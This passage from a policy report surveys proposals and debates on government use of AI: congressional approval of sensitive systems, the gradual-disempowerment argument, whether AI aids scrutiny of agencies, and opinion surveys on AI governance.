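The Institute for Law & AI wants the US Congress to approve major government AI systems before anyone uses them. Congress would first list the most sensitive uses and ban AI from them by default. These could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country. A president who wanted an exception would describe the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could negotiate changes and would then vote on an ordinary bill. The ban would still cover every other system, and officials who deliberately broke it would face penalties.

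The proposal is modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the person in charge. Legislators can also judge a particular system more easily than they can foresee every way one might go wrong. The proposal would exempt simple, specialised AI and let agencies develop and test prototypes without permission.

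The main objection is that Congress is already gridlocked and knows little about AI. The proposal's answer is a new congressional office of technical experts, with separate staff for each party. The office would help Congress understand AI, but it couldn't make a president's own party reject what he asks for. Withdrawing approval could also be harder than giving it, because a president could veto a bill to end an approved system, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Automatic expiry dates, which the proposal suggests for especially risky systems, would solve this problem.

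The proposed list leaves out ordinary regulation, so it would not cover most of the systems in this report. The Department of Transportation could still use Gemini to draft rules. But any legislature that wanted to control level 4 or 5 systems could use the same procedure and name "enacting general rules" as a protected use.

A legislature's consent is worth less if its members don't know what they are approving. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters, and its members later learned that ChatGPT had written it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, call it the first law written entirely by AI. They warn that legislators will give up their own power if they use AI mainly to write down what party leaders or interest groups want. A representative could gain power by using AI to turn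 her own principles into a bill instead of borrowing a lobbyist's draft.

### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. A government relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reasons to keep them fairly healthy, educated and content. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, those reasons would weaken even if everyone kept the right to vote.

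People could lose political influence gradually, without anyone plotting to take it or suddenly seizing power. A ministry might automate its inspections because software is cheaper, and then its drafting because other ministries have done so. AI companies grow richer and lobby for laws that suit them, and AI may also come to produce the media people rely on. Each decision could be sensible by itself, but Kulveit and colleagues think the combined loss of human influence could become irreversible.

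Political scientists have similarly argued that rulers who live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and often give them less say. But the comparison has limits, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly, because most have stopped working, yet politicians court them for their votes. A defender could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows how long voting rights would last without that dependence.

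Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people would lose control this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence and help them prevent it. This argument works better for individuals than for societies, because everyone might see that ministries were handing too much control to AI systems and still be unable to agree on which ministry should stop.

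Researchers also disagree about whether to treat AI systems as holders of power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat certain advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* instead compares large models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, and calls it a mistake to see them as developing into self-motivated agents. Someone who takes the second view of a government's policymaking system would focus on the people who choose its objective and pay for it. That view doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument requires only that AI replace human work.

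### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Caputo makes the optimistic case. Modern governments need specialists to regulate complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to check the specialists' work. American law now requires more procedures as a result. When the Environmental Protection Agency recently revised its limit on fine particles, changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

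AI could make such a record much easier to use. A bakery owner could ask a chatbot how the rule would affect her business and get an answer linked to the original documents. The chatbot could then help her turn a complaint into an objection that the agency has to address. Legislators' staff could ask which assumptions the agency's conclusion depends on.

For example, suppose a rule costs $100 million now and prevents $200 million of damage in 20 years. Economists discount future benefits, and at 3% a year the benefit is worth about $111 million today:

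*200 / 1.03^20 ≈ 111*

At a 7% discount rate, the benefit is worth about $52 million, so the rule looks wasteful. The conclusion flips at a rate of about 3.5%. An agency might mention its chosen rate once, in an appendix. A tool that put the rate on the first page would help a legislator more than another hundred pages of analysis.

Caputo would pair these tools with three legal changes. Agencies would keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they use. A significant change to a system would count as changing the rule it applies, so the agency would have to follow the proper procedure again. Courts would give more weight to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

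Caputo thinks AI can help apply fixed criteria to benefit claims and organise scientific evidence for a technical rule, but can't settle conflicts of values, such as privacy against security, or drug safety against quick access for patients. A system that claims to resolve these conflicts risks what he calls "values laundering", hiding a choice about values behind apparent neutrality. If the city describes 43 as the "optimal" diesel threshold, it hides its decision about the price of residents' time. He acknowledges that human experts do this too. He would have AI set out the options and show who gains and loses, then let democratic institutions choose, which leaves little room for a level 5 system.

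The agency would also control the chatbot that explained its proposals, and could make it stress the benefits and play down the drawbacks. Caputo suggests requiring the chatbot to present the best arguments for credible alternatives and having an outside body check a sample of its answers.

The economist James Broughel thinks this optimism overlooks incentives. His *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) responds to a shorter essay in which Caputo argued that AI could improve bureaucracy. Broughel's main objection is that an agency's published reasons may not be the reasons it acted on. If officials have already decided what they want, AI will help them write a better-looking justification for the same decision.

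He also expects AI to make public comments less useful as a source of information. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that its author had something at stake and knew the subject. If half of 500 comments are useful, an official who has time to read only 100, chosen at random, will find about 50 useful ones. If software adds 49,500 polished but empty comments, she has only about a two in five chance of finding even one. People with real knowledge may then stop writing. This would be a loss, because a government survey of 52 American programme offices found that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in almost all of them. Caputo's proposal to group comments by subject would reduce the reading, but the official still wouldn't know which claims are true.

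In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he argues that advanced AI might create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. An official has less to gain from a false explanation if she knows that thousands of outsiders can test her reasoning. Caputo accepts that it is an open question whether people will use AI this way.

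Robodebt partly supports both Broughel and Caputo. Broughel could point out that officials had plenty of information and withheld it because they wanted the savings. Caputo could answer that an outsider with AI and the scheme's records might have found the averaging error within days. But the government controlled those records, so Caputo's case depends more on disclosure rules that agencies can't easily evade than on how good the AI is.

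### What people tell pollsters

Public support for AI in government varies widely with the survey question. In 2019 IE University in Madrid asked about 2,500 adults in eight European countries whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter were in favour. In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, including 66% of respondents in Spain, although 69% of British respondents were opposed. In China 75% were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed.

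The surveys covered different countries and were two years apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But the 2021 question combined having fewer politicians with having more AI, so someone who was just angry with her representatives could easily have said yes.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults on what role AI should play in various tasks. Most said it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country, but about 70% accepted a role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. Michigan's software failed badly at that job. People may feel safer with AI that checks on others than with AI that makes rules for everyone, even though an accusation of fraud can harm one person far more than a new parking charge.

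In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge decisions made by European Union politicians, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, though they thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. A government could exploit this preference for human involvement by having a person approve everything the AI produces, since the participants judged a description and couldn't see how carefully anyone had checked the AI's work.

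None of these questions specified what limits the AI would have or who could reverse its decisions. An American who rejects AI in government might accept a toll that varies between $2 and $6 under a formula her state legislature approved, and might not think of it as AI policymaking.
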